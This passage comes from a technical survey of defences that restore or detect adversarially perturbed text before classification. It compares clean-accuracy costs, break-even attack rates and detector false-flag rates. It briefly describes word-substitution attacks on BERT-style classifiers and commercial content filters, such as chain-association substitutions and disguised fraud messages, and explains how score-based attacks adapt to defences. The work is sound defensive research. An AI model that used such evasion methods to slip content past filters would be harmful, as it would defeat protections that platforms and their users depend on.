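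Standard tests may understate this mismatch. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), a paper on images, argues that clean accuracy looks good when the test images come from the same collection as the classifier's training images. Purification is more likely to cause mistakes on images from elsewhere, even though the classifier can identify them without it. The tests of text defences in the table below also mostly use clean texts from the same dataset as the classifier's training texts. A filler tuned on film reviews might do more harm to a restaurant review than to another film review.

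### Associative graph-based recovery

A defence can limit how much accuracy it loses on clean text by editing only words that are rare in ordinary text. Huang and Chen (2024), in *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems*, use this approach against attacks on Chinese text. Their attacker replaces a word by following a chain of associations. For example, the Chinese word for "naive" leads to the English word "naive", which sounds like three Chinese characters that mean "take clothes".

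Huang and Chen store such links in a graph that covers translation, pronunciation, abbreviations, and characters that look alike or split into parts. The recovery step uses no masked language model. It replaces a token only if the token is missing from the normal vocabulary and appears in the graph, and the replacement is a normal word that the graph links to it.

They tested the method on offensive posts with six classifiers, two of them commercial content filters. It raised accuracy on attacked posts by 37.8 to 57.0 points. On the clean test set of 2,000 offensive and inoffensive texts, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.3 points for Alibaba's filter to a gain of 0.3 points for a recurrent network. BERT gained 0.2 points, or four texts.

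These results favour the defence because the attacker took its substitutes from the same graph the defence uses. A new kind of association would be missing from that graph. The method also can't undo a substitute that is in the normal vocabulary, because it leaves such words unchanged to protect clean text.

### Why a loss is likely but not inevitable

Let y be a text's true label, x the text and z = R(x) the restored version. The restorer sees only x, so z can't contain more information about y than x does. This is the data processing inequality:

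I(y; x) ≥ I(y; z)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality still holds when BERT uses its knowledge of English. That knowledge helps to interpret the text, but it is the same for every input and contains no evidence about what this particular writer thought of the film.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for accuracy in two-class tasks. The best possible classifier of z makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier of x, because a classifier that receives x could compute R(x) itself and then do whatever a classifier of z would do.

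Restoration can still help real classifiers because they are not the best possible. A misspelling such as "beuatiful" contains nearly all the information in "beautiful", but a classifier may be unable to use it if the misspelling's fragments never appeared in its training data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines information relative to a limited family of predictors. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such gains don't violate the original inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

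Turgeman and Tirer also show how the gain depends on the classifier's training. In their model, each class is a cloud of points around its own mean in d dimensions. The classifier estimates the two means from N training examples per class and assigns a new point to the nearer one. If S is the squared distance from each mean to the midpoint between them, divided by the variance of the noise, the error rate is approximately

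Q( √S / √(1 + (d/2S + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The processing step reduces the number of dimensions from d to k while keeping the class means just as far apart, so k replaces d in the formula. With S = 4, d = 1,000 and k = 100, the formula gives:

| Training examples per class | Error without processing | Error with processing |
|---|---|---|
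| 50 | 14.4% | 3.8% |
| 5,000 | 2.41% | 2.29% |
| Unlimited | 2.28% | 2.28% |

Processing the data helps a poorly trained classifier a lot but a well-trained one hardly at all. Turgeman and Tirer's classifier also trains on the processed data, whereas most restoration methods leave the classifier unchanged. For an unchanged classifier, they note that processing should obviously help if it brings the inputs closer to the training data. Restoration does this for attacked text, but clean text usually resembles the training data already, so most edits can only move it away.

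The theory doesn't require restoration to lower accuracy on clean text, though. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with MaskPure than without it in two of nine tests on AG's News, counting all three ways of combining the copies. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) found that a vote among several rewriting methods could also raise clean accuracy.

By the same reasoning, restoration should help less when the classifier already handles damaged text well, and two studies from 2026 support this. When Hassan and colleagues replaced their word-counting classifier with BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical papers, correction made little or no measurable difference on 103 scanned abstracts. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* applied grammar correction to questions with typing errors before four language models answered them.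 The correction gave little or no reliable improvement, and for one type of error it lowered the accuracy of all four models. Correction can also fail to help because the repairs are poor, as with the token-based defence that Zhu and colleagues tried on mathematics problems, though that defence did no damage to clean inputs.

### The accuracy-robustness trade-off is a different problem

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a loss of clean accuracy caused by training the classifier to resist attacks. In the paper's model, the label y is +1 or −1. One feature of each input equals y with probability p, say 95%, and an attacker can't change it by much. Each of the many other features is weakly related to y, with mean ηy and variance 1, but their average predicts y almost perfectly.

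A classifier that uses this average can exceed 99% clean accuracy. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η against the true label moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, which cuts accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the one strong feature, and accuracy is then 95% both with and without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict affects any classifier of such data. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, accuracy under attack is at most

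δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

In that account, the classifier loses clean accuracy because it no longer uses some useful features. A restorer normally leaves the classifier unchanged, so any accuracy lost on clean text comes from the restorer's edits to that text.

The theorem covers every classifier, including a restorer combined with a classifier, but it relies on an attack that makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. A misspelling such as "beuatiful" doesn't make a favourable review look like a normal unfavourable one, so a restorer can correct it with little risk to clean text. An attack that replaces one ordinary word with another is closer to the theorem's attack, because clean reviews contain the same words.

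Huang and Chen also found that adversarial training raised accuracy on both attacked and clean posts. This result may well be compatible with the findings of Tsipras and colleagues, although Huang and Chen call it strange and contrary to them. Tsipras and colleagues report the same benefit for classifiers with few training examples, where attacked examples act as extra data, and a loss only as the training set grows. Huang and Chen had 8,000 training texts.

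### The measured costs

Most tests of clean accuracy use about 1,000 texts, which is few for measuring a cost of one or two points. If a is the share of n texts turned from right to wrong and b the share turned from wrong to right, the standard error of the clean cost is

√( (a + b − (a − b)²) / n )

Suppose that, on 1,000 clean texts, restoration makes 21 correct predictions wrong and 10 wrong predictions correct. Accuracy then falls by 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. The papers on DISP, purification and MaskPure don't report these two counts, so the table below treats the accuracies with and without restoration as if they came from separate samples. This gives an upper limit on the standard error, since the same texts tend to be easy or hard in both cases.

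*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of image defences for AI agents, defines clean cost in the same way but follows a better practice by reporting a 95% interval for it. The study computes the interval by randomly resampling the test inputs 10,000 times, keeping each input's two results together. With 1,000 questions about text in images, it could confirm that one purifier had a clean cost above 20 points and two others had clean costs below 8.

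In the table, a minus sign means that the defence raised accuracy.

| Defence | Clean texts | Without | With | Clean cost (points) | Standard error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | SST-2, 872 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| DISP | IMDb, 25,000 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Spelling corrector | SST-2, 872 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Spelling corrector | IMDb, 25,000 | 94.3% | 91.9% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
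| Mask-Defense | AG's News, 1,000 | – | – | at most 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Mask-Defense | Yelp, 1,000 | – | – | at most 1.3 | 0.4 |
| BERT-Defense | SST-2, 1,000 | 90.1% | 87.3% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| BERT-Defense | IMDb, 1,000 | 93.6% | 91.1% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| UMPS | SST-2, 1,000 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| UMPS | IMDb, 1,000 | 93.6% | 91.9% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Purification | IMDb, 1,000 | 94.1% | 93.0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
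| Purification | AG's News, 1,000 | 92.0% | 90.6% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| MaskPure | AG's News, 1,000 | 95.9% | 95.6–96.3% | −0.4 to 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Graph-based recovery, BERT | Offensive posts, 2,000 | – | – | −0.2 | about 1.0 |
| Graph-based recovery, Alibaba's filter | Offensive posts, 2,000 | – | – | 1.3 | about 1.0 |

The IMDb figures for DISP and the corrector assume that Zhou and colleagues used the full test set. Huang and Chen give only the changes in clean accuracy, so the standard errors for their method assume an accuracy of about 88%.

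Mask-Defense's figures are upper limits. Among the other methods, only four accuracy losses are about two standard errors or more above zero: DISP's and the corrector's on IMDb, and both of BERT-Defense's. The remaining losses may be real, but these tests aren't precise enough to distinguish a one-point loss from none. The results also don't support ranking the methods, especially as the classifiers and samples differ. They do suggest that losses above about three points are unusual for these methods on film reviews and news. Earlier experiments found a five-point loss when a recogniser replaced unfamiliar names in a paraphrase task.

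Text length has no simple effect on the accuracy losses in the table. The spelling corrector loses more accuracy on long reviews than on short ones, as expected of a method that wrongly flags words at a steady rate. Mask-Defense changes at most three words per text and loses about as much accuracy on short news items as on long reviews. The loss also depends on the task, because a wrong edit does the most harm where the label depends on a single word.

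### How many inputs must be attacked

Let s be the share of incoming texts that are attacked, c the clean cost and g the gain in accuracy on attacked inputs. Restoration loses c on a share 1 − s of the inputs and gains g on the rest, so it raises overall accuracy if

s·g > (1 − s)·c, or s > c / (c + g)

For DISP on IMDb, c is 0.53 points and g is 7.40, so the break-even share is 0.53 / 7.93, or about 7%. The same calculation gives very different results elsewhere:

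| Defence and attack | Evaluation | Clean cost | Gain under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP, IMDb, one changed word | Static | 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% |
| Spelling corrector, IMDb, one changed word | Static | 2.4 | 2.1 | 53% |
| Spelling corrector, SST-2, one changed word | Static | 0.6 | 14.7 | 4% |
| BERT-Defense, SST-2, PWWS | Probably static | 2.8 | 24.0 | 10% |
| Graph-based recovery, Alibaba's filter | Probably static | 1.3 | 45.2 | 3% |
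| Purification, IMDb, TextFooler, 12 candidates | Dynamic | 1.1 | 61.1 | 2% |
| Purification, AG's News, BERT-Attack, 48 candidates | Dynamic | 1.4 | 8.4 | 14% |

On IMDb, the spelling corrector lowers overall accuracy unless more than half of all reviews are attacked. On SST-2 the threshold is 4%, because a changed word does much more damage to a short sentence, so there is more lost accuracy to recover.

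A low break-even share can reflect a damaging attack as much as a good defence. Changing one word cut BERT's accuracy on IMDb by only 8.6 points, so even a perfect restorer could have recovered no more than that. TextFooler cut it by 73.7 points, so purification had far more to recover. Break-even shares measured on static attacks are also likely to be too low, since an attacker who can query the defended system usually reduces the gain.

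Uncertainty about the accuracy loss on clean text also makes the break-even share uncertain. If purification's loss on IMDb were two standard errors higher, it would be 3.3 points, and the break-even share would rise from 2% to 5%. For DISP on IMDb, the same two-standard-error increase would raise the share from about 1% to 11%.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. If a missed attack does m times as much harm as an error on clean text, the break-even share becomes c / (c + m·g). With m = 10, the spelling corrector's share on IMDb falls from 53% to 10%. For a filter that blocks legitimate messages by mistake, m may need to be below 1.

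A test set with a large share of attacks can hide any loss of accuracy on clean text. In *ReCAST*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 real Chinese text messages. About three quarters were fraud, gambling or pornography, and most of those were disguised to evade filters. Putting a separate restorer in front of a classifier raised overall accuracy from 75.8% to 83.4% and roughly doubled the average response time.

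They don't report accuracy on the harmless messages separately. If restoration had lowered accuracy on those by 4 points, it would have needed to raise accuracy on the others by about 11.5 points to produce the same overall result. Restoration would then break even if the others made up about 26% of messages. That is well below their share of the test set, but it could be far above their share of all the messages a phone network carries.

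## Limiting the cost by restoring less or training for restoration

Training the classifier on restored text can reduce the accuracy lost on clean text by removing the part of the loss that occurs because restored text is unfamiliar to the classifier. But it can't bring back a word that decided the label once the restorer has overwritten it. To avoid that damage, a defence has to edit less, for example by restoring an input only when a detector flags it as attacked.

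### How RMLM works

RMLM, the defence of Wang and colleagues against synonym attacks, trains the classifier and the restorer together. It treats every incoming text in the same way:

1. It picks 25% of the tokens at random (15% on SST-2). It replaces half of these with a random synonym, 20% with a mask, 10% with an "unknown" marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the last 10% alone.
2. BERT reads the corrupted text and computes a probability for every vocabulary word at every position.
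3. RMLM draws a word at each position from these probabilities, which gives a complete new text. It does this twice.
4. The classifier labels both texts. If the labels differ, RMLM can reject the input as an attack.
5. If RMLM doesn't reject the input, it returns the classifier's output for whichever text the classifier is more confident about.

This takes one pass through BERT and two through the classifier, compared with 22 passes for LMAg.

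The synonyms come from a table with up to 32 entries per word. Wang and colleagues did not filter it, so the entries for "glad" include "regrets" and "sword". They fine-tuned BERT to recover the original words from texts corrupted in this way, which trained it to correct visible wrong words as well as fill masks. A version trained with BERT's ordinary masking instead had 29.7% accuracy under the PWWS attack on IMDb, compared with 47.6% for their standard version.

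To draw a word in step 3, RMLM adds random noise to BERT's scores and takes the highest:

w = argmaxᵥ (hᵥ + gᵥ), where gᵥ = −log(−log Uᵥ)

Here hᵥ is BERT's score for word v, and Uᵥ is a random number between 0 and 1. This picks each word with exactly the probability that BERT gives it.

Picking the single highest-scoring word (the argmax) gives no gradient for training BERT, because a small change in BERT's scores usually leaves the chosen word the same. RMLM therefore replaces the argmax with a softmax during joint training. The classifier then receives a weighted mixture of words at each position, so its errors can be used to train both models to predict the correct label. RMLM corrupts and samples afresh on every pass, so the classifier sees many versions of each training text.

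### What joint training recovers

Wang and colleagues tested parts of RMLM separately on IMDb. They measured clean accuracy on all 25,000 test reviews and ran attacks on samples of 1,000, with the attacker querying the defended system. These are the results for BERT as the classifier:

| | Clean | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no defence | 92.6% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
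| Ordinary classifier, random corruption | 91.8% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary classifier, BERT restorer | 89.0% | 15.8% | 36.9% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary classifier, both | 88.7% | 16.3% | 39.7% | 2.9% |
| Joint training, both | 92.4% | 39.1% | 51.6% | 17.7% |
| Joint training, both, with rejection (full RMLM) | 92.3% | 47.6% | 54.7% | 32.5% |
| Jointly trained classifier on its own | 92.6% | 38.3% | 33.6% | 33.8% |

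With an ordinary classifier, the restorer damages clean text more than random corruption does. Random corruption changes at most a quarter of the tokens, whereas the restorer samples a new word at every position and doesn't always pick the most probable one.

With joint training, corrupting and restoring clean text lowers performance by 0.2 points instead of 3.9. Li, Song and Qiu saw the same effect when they shared one model between the two tasks, but they had only 100 reviews. The result here comes from 25,000 reviews, so chance can't explain a recovery of this size.

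The last row of the table shows the benefit of training without restoring. Wang and colleagues deployed the jointly trained classifier without the corruption, the restorer or the rejection step. It lost almost no accuracy on clean text and did as well against BERT-Attack as the full system. The omitted components added 21 points against TextFooler and 9 against PWWS. A service that mainly faces attacks like BERT-Attack could therefore train with a restorer and deploy the classifier without it.

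Joint training did not preserve every classifier's clean accuracy. On IMDb, full RMLM raised a recurrent network's clean accuracy from 89.8% to 90.1% but lowered a convolutional network's from 89.3% to 86.4%. On SST-2, it lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points for BERT, 2.8 for the recurrent network and 1.4 for the convolutional network.

### Rejecting an input when two samples disagree

RMLM's rejection step relies on the idea that BERT can't restore an attacked text with much certainty, so two samples from it may get different labels. The same can happen with a clean text, especially a short one. To limit such errors, Wang and colleagues use the entropy of the classifier's output, which is low when the classifier is confident:

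S = −Σ P(m) log P(m)

The sum runs over the classes m. RMLM rejects an input only if the two labels differ and both entropies are below a threshold τ. Wang and colleagues run the disagreement test on the training set and set τ to the average entropy of the predictions on the clean texts it wrongly flags.

Suppose τ is 0.4 in a two-class task. If the classifier gives one sample a 95% probability of being positive and the other a 95% probability of being negative, both entropies are 0.20 and RMLM rejects the input. If the second sample is only 60% likely to be negative, its entropy is 0.67, and RMLM accepts the input and returns "positive".

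A rejected input gets the special label −1. Wang and colleagues count this as an error when the input is clean, so their clean accuracies include the cost of false flags:

| Clean accuracy (BERT) | IMDb | AG's News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6% | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| RMLM without rejection | 92.4% | 94.1% | 88.3% |
| RMLM with rejection and threshold | 92.3% | 94.1% | 87.9% |
| RMLM with rejection, no threshold | 90.3% | 92.5% | 81.6% |

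The threshold nearly eliminates the loss that rejection causes on clean text, even on SST-2, where rejection without it lowers accuracy by 6.7 points. Full RMLM still loses 3.1 points on SST-2, and 2.7 of those come from corruption and restoration, despite the joint training. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the short sentences and the small training set of 6,920 examples.

They also mixed attacked and clean SST-2 sentences and counted how many of each RMLM flagged. With the threshold, it flagged 2.9% of the clean sentences and 5.9% of the attacked ones. Without the threshold, it flagged 11.9% and 29.8%. The rates for clean sentences are higher than the losses in clean accuracy, probably in part because the classifier would have mislabelled some of those sentences anyway.

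Rejection had a large effect when the attacker queried the defended system, even though the detector flagged attacked sentences only about twice as often as clean ones. Without rejection, accuracy under BERT-Attack was 27.2% on AG's News and 5.2% on SST-2, lower than the 38.8% and 16.1% with no defence. With rejection and the threshold, accuracy rose to 48.1% and 18.5%.

Random sampling may explain this. Each query draws new words, which gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake, and the attack stops at the first wrong label. Without rejection, BERT-Attack made an average of 458 queries per successful attack on AG's News. Rejection blocks some of these chance errors, and a rejected query does not count as a success.

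The break-even formula of the previous section gives the share of inputs that must be attacked before RMLM raises overall accuracy. For SST-2:

| Attack | Gain with threshold | Break-even share | Gain without threshold | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 30.8 points | 9% | 35.0 points | 21% |
| PWWS | 11.9 points | 21% | 21.1 points | 31% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.4 points | 57% | 8.8 points | 52% |

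On IMDb with the threshold, the share is about 1% or less for all three attacks. On SST-2, removing the threshold makes sense only if attacks are very common, and against BERT-Attack neither version is worth using unless more than half of all inputs are attacks.

Methods that change only the classifier's training did better in some of these tests. Flooding-X, which stops the training loss from falling too far, left clean accuracy on SST-2 unchanged at 91.0%. Its accuracy was 38.0% under PWWS and 29.8% under BERT-Attack, compared with 34.9% and 18.5% for RMLM. RMLM was clearly ahead only under TextFooler, with 52.6% to Flooding-X's 32.7%.

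### Restoring only flagged inputs

A system can send most inputs straight to the classifier and restore only those that a detector flags. If f is the share of clean inputs that it flags and d is the drop in accuracy on those inputs, then

clean cost = f × d

The gain on attacked text also shrinks, because the system doesn't restore the attacks it fails to detect. Suppose that restoring every input lowers the score on clean text by 3 points and raises it on attacked text by 30, so that restoration breaks even when 9% of inputs are attacks. A detector that flags 2% of clean inputs and 90% of attacked ones would reduce the gain to about 27 points. If restoration damages the flagged clean inputs as much as it would any others, the loss on clean text falls to 0.06 points, and restoration breaks even when only 0.2% of inputs are attacks.

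That estimate is too optimistic because a detector tends to flag clean inputs with odd wording or an uncertain label, which a restorer is also more likely to get wrong. If restoration reduced accuracy on the flagged inputs by 30%, accuracy on clean text would fall by 0.6 points and the break-even share would be about 2%.

Yang and Li (2023), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, apply this idea in RAPID. They first attack their own training texts with PWWS, TextFooler and BAE, an attack that takes replacement words from a masked language model. They then train one BERT model with three outputs:

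- the label of a clean text
- whether a text has been attacked
- the correct label of an attacked text

The training loss is the sum of the errors of all three outputs. Each text counts only towards the outputs that apply to it, so attacked texts don't directly affect the error for clean labels.

When the model flags an input, RAPID assumes that the current label is false and runs PWWS against its own classifier until the label changes, rather than trying to recover the original words. It makes three versions of the input this way, compares their internal representations, and returns the label of the version most similar to the other two.

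One of Yang and Li's examples is a favourable review of the film *Satin Rouge*, which "shows that the idea of women's self-actualization knows few continental divides". An attack changed "shows" to "indicate", "idea" to "estimate", "knows" to "screw" and "divides" to "split". RAPID replaced "screw" with "bang", which restored the correct label although the sentence made no more sense than before.

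These are the results on SST-2. DeepWordBug and CLARE, an attack that also uses a language model, were not among the attacks in training:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Attacks detected | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 23.4% | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| TextFooler | 16.2% | 94.0% | 89.7% |
| BAE | 35.2% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DeepWordBug | 30.7% | 95.4% | 81.9% |
| CLARE | 2.6% | 62.5% | 65.3% |

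The evaluation was static, since Yang and Li made the attacked texts first and then repaired them. The BAE figures are slightly inconsistent. Detecting 79% of the successful attacks and repairing those at Yang and Li's reported rate of 99% would raise accuracy only to about 80%. The jointly trained classifier may label some undetected attacks correctly without repair.

RAPID repaired 98.6% to nearly 100% of detected attacks on the two sentiment datasets, but repair is easier with only two classes. Once a detector has correctly found a successful attack, the other label must be right, and RAPID only has to switch to it. On Yahoo's ten topics, where knowing that a label is wrong doesn't identify the right one, RAPID still repaired 92% to 96% of detected attacks.

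The same rule makes false flags expensive. If RAPID flags a clean review that the classifier had right, it attacks the review until the label is wrong. If the classifier had it wrong, RAPID corrects it. With two classes, and if PWWS always succeeds,

clean cost = f × (a − (1 − a)) = f × (2a − 1)

where a is the classifier's accuracy on the flagged clean inputs. Yang and Li report a false-flag rate of about 2%. If the classifier is as accurate on flagged SST-2 sentences as on the rest, at 91.5%, the cost is about 1.7 points. If it gets only three quarters of them right, the cost is 1 point.

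Yang and Li call the loss on clean text very slight. But the clean accuracies they list beside RAPID's repair results are identical to those of an ordinary classifier, so those figures don't include the effects of joint training or false flags. In a separate comparison, the training alone lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points on AG's News and 0.2 on SST-2, left it unchanged on Amazon reviews, and raised it by 0.2 on Yahoo.

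RAPID's false-flag rate may have been below 2%, judging by the reported timings. It processed 200 clean texts from each dataset in about 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, while repairing a single text took at least 0.57 seconds. At a 2% rate, it would have had to repair about four of the 200, which would take more than two seconds. Either RAPID flagged almost none of the texts, or the timings excluded repairs.

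Restoring only flagged inputs also saves computation. On AG's News, RAPID took 1.2 seconds for the 200 clean texts and 260 to 299 seconds for 200 attacked ones. Training offsets some of this saving, since running the three attacks takes about 1.9 seconds per SST-2 sentence, or about three and a half hours for the whole training set.

### MLMD and GradMLMD

A detector can also use a published masked language model without further training, and need attacked texts only to set a threshold. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, do this with MLMD, which tests how easily small changes alter the label:

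1. It masks one word of the input.
2. RoBERTa fills the gap with each of its three most probable words, which gives three new texts.
3. The classifier labels all three.
4. MLMD repeats this for every other word, always starting from the original input.
5. It computes the share of new texts that keep the input's label, and flags the input if this share is below a threshold.

Clean texts mostly keep their label, so their scores cluster near 1. Attacked texts change label more often. Zhang and colleagues theorize that attacked texts lie outside the region of ordinary language and that the language model's predictions pull them back in. A simpler explanation, which also fits Mask-Defense's results, is that many attacked texts lie close to the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues themselves give this as the reason TextFooler's texts are easy to detect.

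They also tested MLMD without refilling, so the classifier read the masked texts. On AG's News, accuracy at detecting TextFooler's attacks on BERT fell only from 98.3% to 96.1%. Most of the signal must therefore come from hiding the word, with a smaller contribution from the language model.

MLMD is slow because it classifies three new texts for every word. An average IMDb review of 215 words needs 645 classifications. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* introduces GradMLMD, which masks only the 30% of words with the largest gradients and so needs 195.

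The choice of 30% comes from an analysis of MLMD's results. In each configuration tested, no more than one of the three refills changed the label for at least 70% of words. Skipping all of these words lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 0.9 points. A detector can't know in advance which words these are, but on average 86% of the words GradMLMD skips are among them. GradMLMD's F1 score was at most half a point below MLMD's in 43 of 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack.

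Both papers give accuracy and F1 on sets of 500 clean and 500 attacked texts, but no false-flag rates. Because the sets are balanced, the two scores determine the missing figures. If A is the detection accuracy, t the share of attacks caught and f the share of clean texts flagged, then

t = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

f = t + 1 − 2A

With BERT as the classifier, this gives:

| Detector | Dataset and attack | Accuracy | F1 | Attacks caught | False flags |
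|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLMD | IMDb, TextFooler | 94.6% | 94.7% | 96% | 7% |
| MLMD | IMDb, DeepWordBug | 93.4% | 93.6% | 97% | 10% |
| MLMD | SST-2, TextFooler | 90.1% | 90.3% | 92% | 12% |
| MLMD | SST-2, PWWS | 83.7% | 84.8% | 91% | 24% |
| GradMLMD | IMDb, TextFooler | 95.0% | 95.1% | 97% | 7% |
| GradMLMD | IMDb, DeepWordBug | 93.3% | 93.5% | 96% | 10% |
| GradMLMD, with BERT as filler | SST-2, TextFooler | 84.0% | 84.5% | 87% | 19% |

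Rounding in the published scores makes these estimates uncertain by about one percentage point. The third row may also be too favourable, because the 2025 paper on GradMLMD reports MLMD's accuracy in the same configuration as 87.4% rather than 90.1%, which implies a false-flag rate of 17%.

Some of the pairs of scores published for AG's News are impossible for a balanced set, but the false-flag rate f on such a set can't exceed 2(1 − A), where A is accuracy. For TextFooler, that limit is 3.4% with MLMD and 4.2% with GradMLMD.

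### When a clean input is rejected

Both papers present detection as a way to protect a classifier without lowering its accuracy on clean text. This holds only if the system still labels the flagged inputs. If it rejects them, each clean input among them that the classifier would have labelled correctly becomes an error, so d in the cost formula equals the classifier's accuracy on the flagged inputs.

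The detector wrongly flags 7% of clean texts on IMDb, so rejecting flagged texts could lower clean accuracy by more than 6 points, compared with 0.3 for RMLM and 0.5 for DISP. On SST-2 under PWWS, rejection could lower it by more than 20 points. The loss is smaller if, as seems likely, the detector flags many texts that the classifier already gets wrong.

A service might instead send flagged inputs to a person, so that false alarms add work rather than reduce accuracy. If 1% of IMDb reviews were attacks, a detector that caught 96% of them and flagged 7% of clean reviews would flag about 8% of all reviews, and seven out of eight flagged reviews would be clean.

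Repairing flagged inputs does less harm on clean text than rejecting them. If a restorer caused errors on one in ten flagged clean reviews, accuracy on clean text would fall by 0.7 points. Attacked inputs would also get a label, whereas rejection leaves both clean and attacked inputs unlabeled. The operator of a spam filter may want attacked messages rejected, but rejection does not help someone whose genuine review disappears.

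The thresholds of MLMD and GradMLMD are also wrong for ordinary traffic. The researchers chose them to give the best accuracy or F1, and their test sets were half attacks. Where attacks are rare, a stricter threshold would flag far fewer clean texts but miss some more attacks.

### Leaving suspicious words masked

A defence can also mask a suspicious word without replacing it. This avoids turning "great" into "terrible", but the classifier then has to read text with gaps, which is a problem for an ordinary classifier. In the GradMLMD experiments, leaving the masks in the text lowered accuracy at detecting PWWS attacks on AG's News from 95.9% to 90.3%. The natural remedy is to train the classifier on text that contains masks.

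Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this with DDM, in *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*. DDM extends MI4D, a 2023 defence that inserts masks at random places both in training and when classifying. Unlike MI4D, DDM targets suspicious words.

An earlier version of the paper, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), describes the two stages in detail. For a training text of n tokens and a masking budget b, DDM puts

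M = ⌈n × b⌉

masks in front of the text, and the classifier trains only on this longer version. With a budget of 10%, a 20-token sentence gets two masks. When classifying, DDM scores every token for suspicion, replaces the M highest-scoring tokens with masks, and classifies the result once. In both stages, it sets the part of each mask's vector that encodes its position to zero, so that the location of a mask matters less.

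Yang and colleagues report that average accuracy with DDM is 1.4 to 12.1 points higher than with other defences across four datasets and four attacks. In the 2024 version, the average improvement is 5.0 points. Because these gains are measured against other defences, they are much smaller than gains over an undefended classifier would be. They also can't be used in the break-even formula, which requires the gain over no defence and DDM's own accuracy loss on clean text.

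DDM's design suggests how it would lose accuracy on clean text. It has no step that decides whether an input has been attacked, so it masks M tokens in every text, and the damage to a clean text depends on which words it loses. The 2024 paper illustrates the method with a film review complaining that whoever wrote the screenplay "obviously never consulted any books about Lucille Ball". DDM masks "never" and "Lucille", and later "her" and "many". The rest of the review still makes the verdict clear, but in a one-line review, losing "never" could reverse the verdict.

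Training can't fully prepare the classifier for missing words. DDM's training inserts masks in front of the original words but keeps all of those words, so the classifier learns to tolerate masks but never has to label a text with a word missing. RanMASK's training does remove words, but masking 30% of each text still lowered BERT's clean accuracy on AG's News by 1.6 points in a test by Hoang and colleagues. DDM may lose less accuracy if it masks fewer words, or more on short texts if its scoring selects words that carry the sentiment.

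MI4D avoids this kind of damage because it inserts masks without removing any words. The attacker's words therefore also stay in the input, so protection has to come from a classifier trained to handle disturbed input. Any loss of clean accuracy must come from that training or from the inserted masks.

In other systems, the training seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. RMLM's jointly trained classifier lost 0.03 points on IMDb when it ran alone, and RAPID's joint training lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points on four datasets. But an operator has to retrain each classifier, which rules out commercial models that only their owners can train.

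## Attackers who adapt to the restoration step

Most of the attacks in these tests search by trial and error, keeping a change if it lowers the classifier's score for the true class. A defence can hinder this search by undoing the changes or by making the scores an unreliable guide to which changes work. Both raise accuracy under attack, but only undoing the changes still helps against an attacker who ignores the scores or corrects for their unreliability.

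### The effect of hiding the scores

MaskPure can combine its 11 refilled copies by returning the average of their class probabilities, the share of copies that voted for each class, or only the winning class, which gets a score of 1 while the others get 0. Suppose a synonym lowers the true class's probability from 95% to 60% in every copy. The average falls by 35 points, so the attacker keeps the synonym. Under the other two rules, the attacker sees no change, because all 11 copies still vote for the true class.

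Gietz and Kalita tested all three rules on the same 1,000 items from AG's News, with the same masking and refilling:

| What the system returns | Clean | TextFooler, 50 candidates | TextFooler, 12 candidates | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier's probabilities | 95.9% | 16.5% | 29.5% | 37.1% |
| MaskPure, averaged probabilities | 95.6% | 53.5% | 63.9% | 68.9% |
| MaskPure, vote shares | 95.6% | 69.3% | 76.3% | 79.2% |
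| MaskPure, winning class only | 95.6% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 87.8% |

(The clean accuracies are from the runs with 50 candidates.)

The last two rules always choose the same label when given the same copies. Under TextFooler with 50 candidates, their results differ by 14.7 points, with a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference must come from what the attacker can see. Averaging sometimes chooses a different label from a vote, so the increase from 53.5% to 69.3% may include some real improvement.

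The effect of adding candidates supports this reading. When the attacker receives averaged probabilities, giving TextFooler 50 candidates per word instead of 12 lowers accuracy by 10.4 points. When the attacker receives only the winning class, the same change lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, because extra synonyms help little if the attacker can't tell which ones are better.

MaskPure gains 67.5 points with its best rule, but 30.5 of them come from changing the rule rather than recovering words. Some of the other 37.0 come from the randomness of the masking, which makes even the averaged scores vary from one query to the next.

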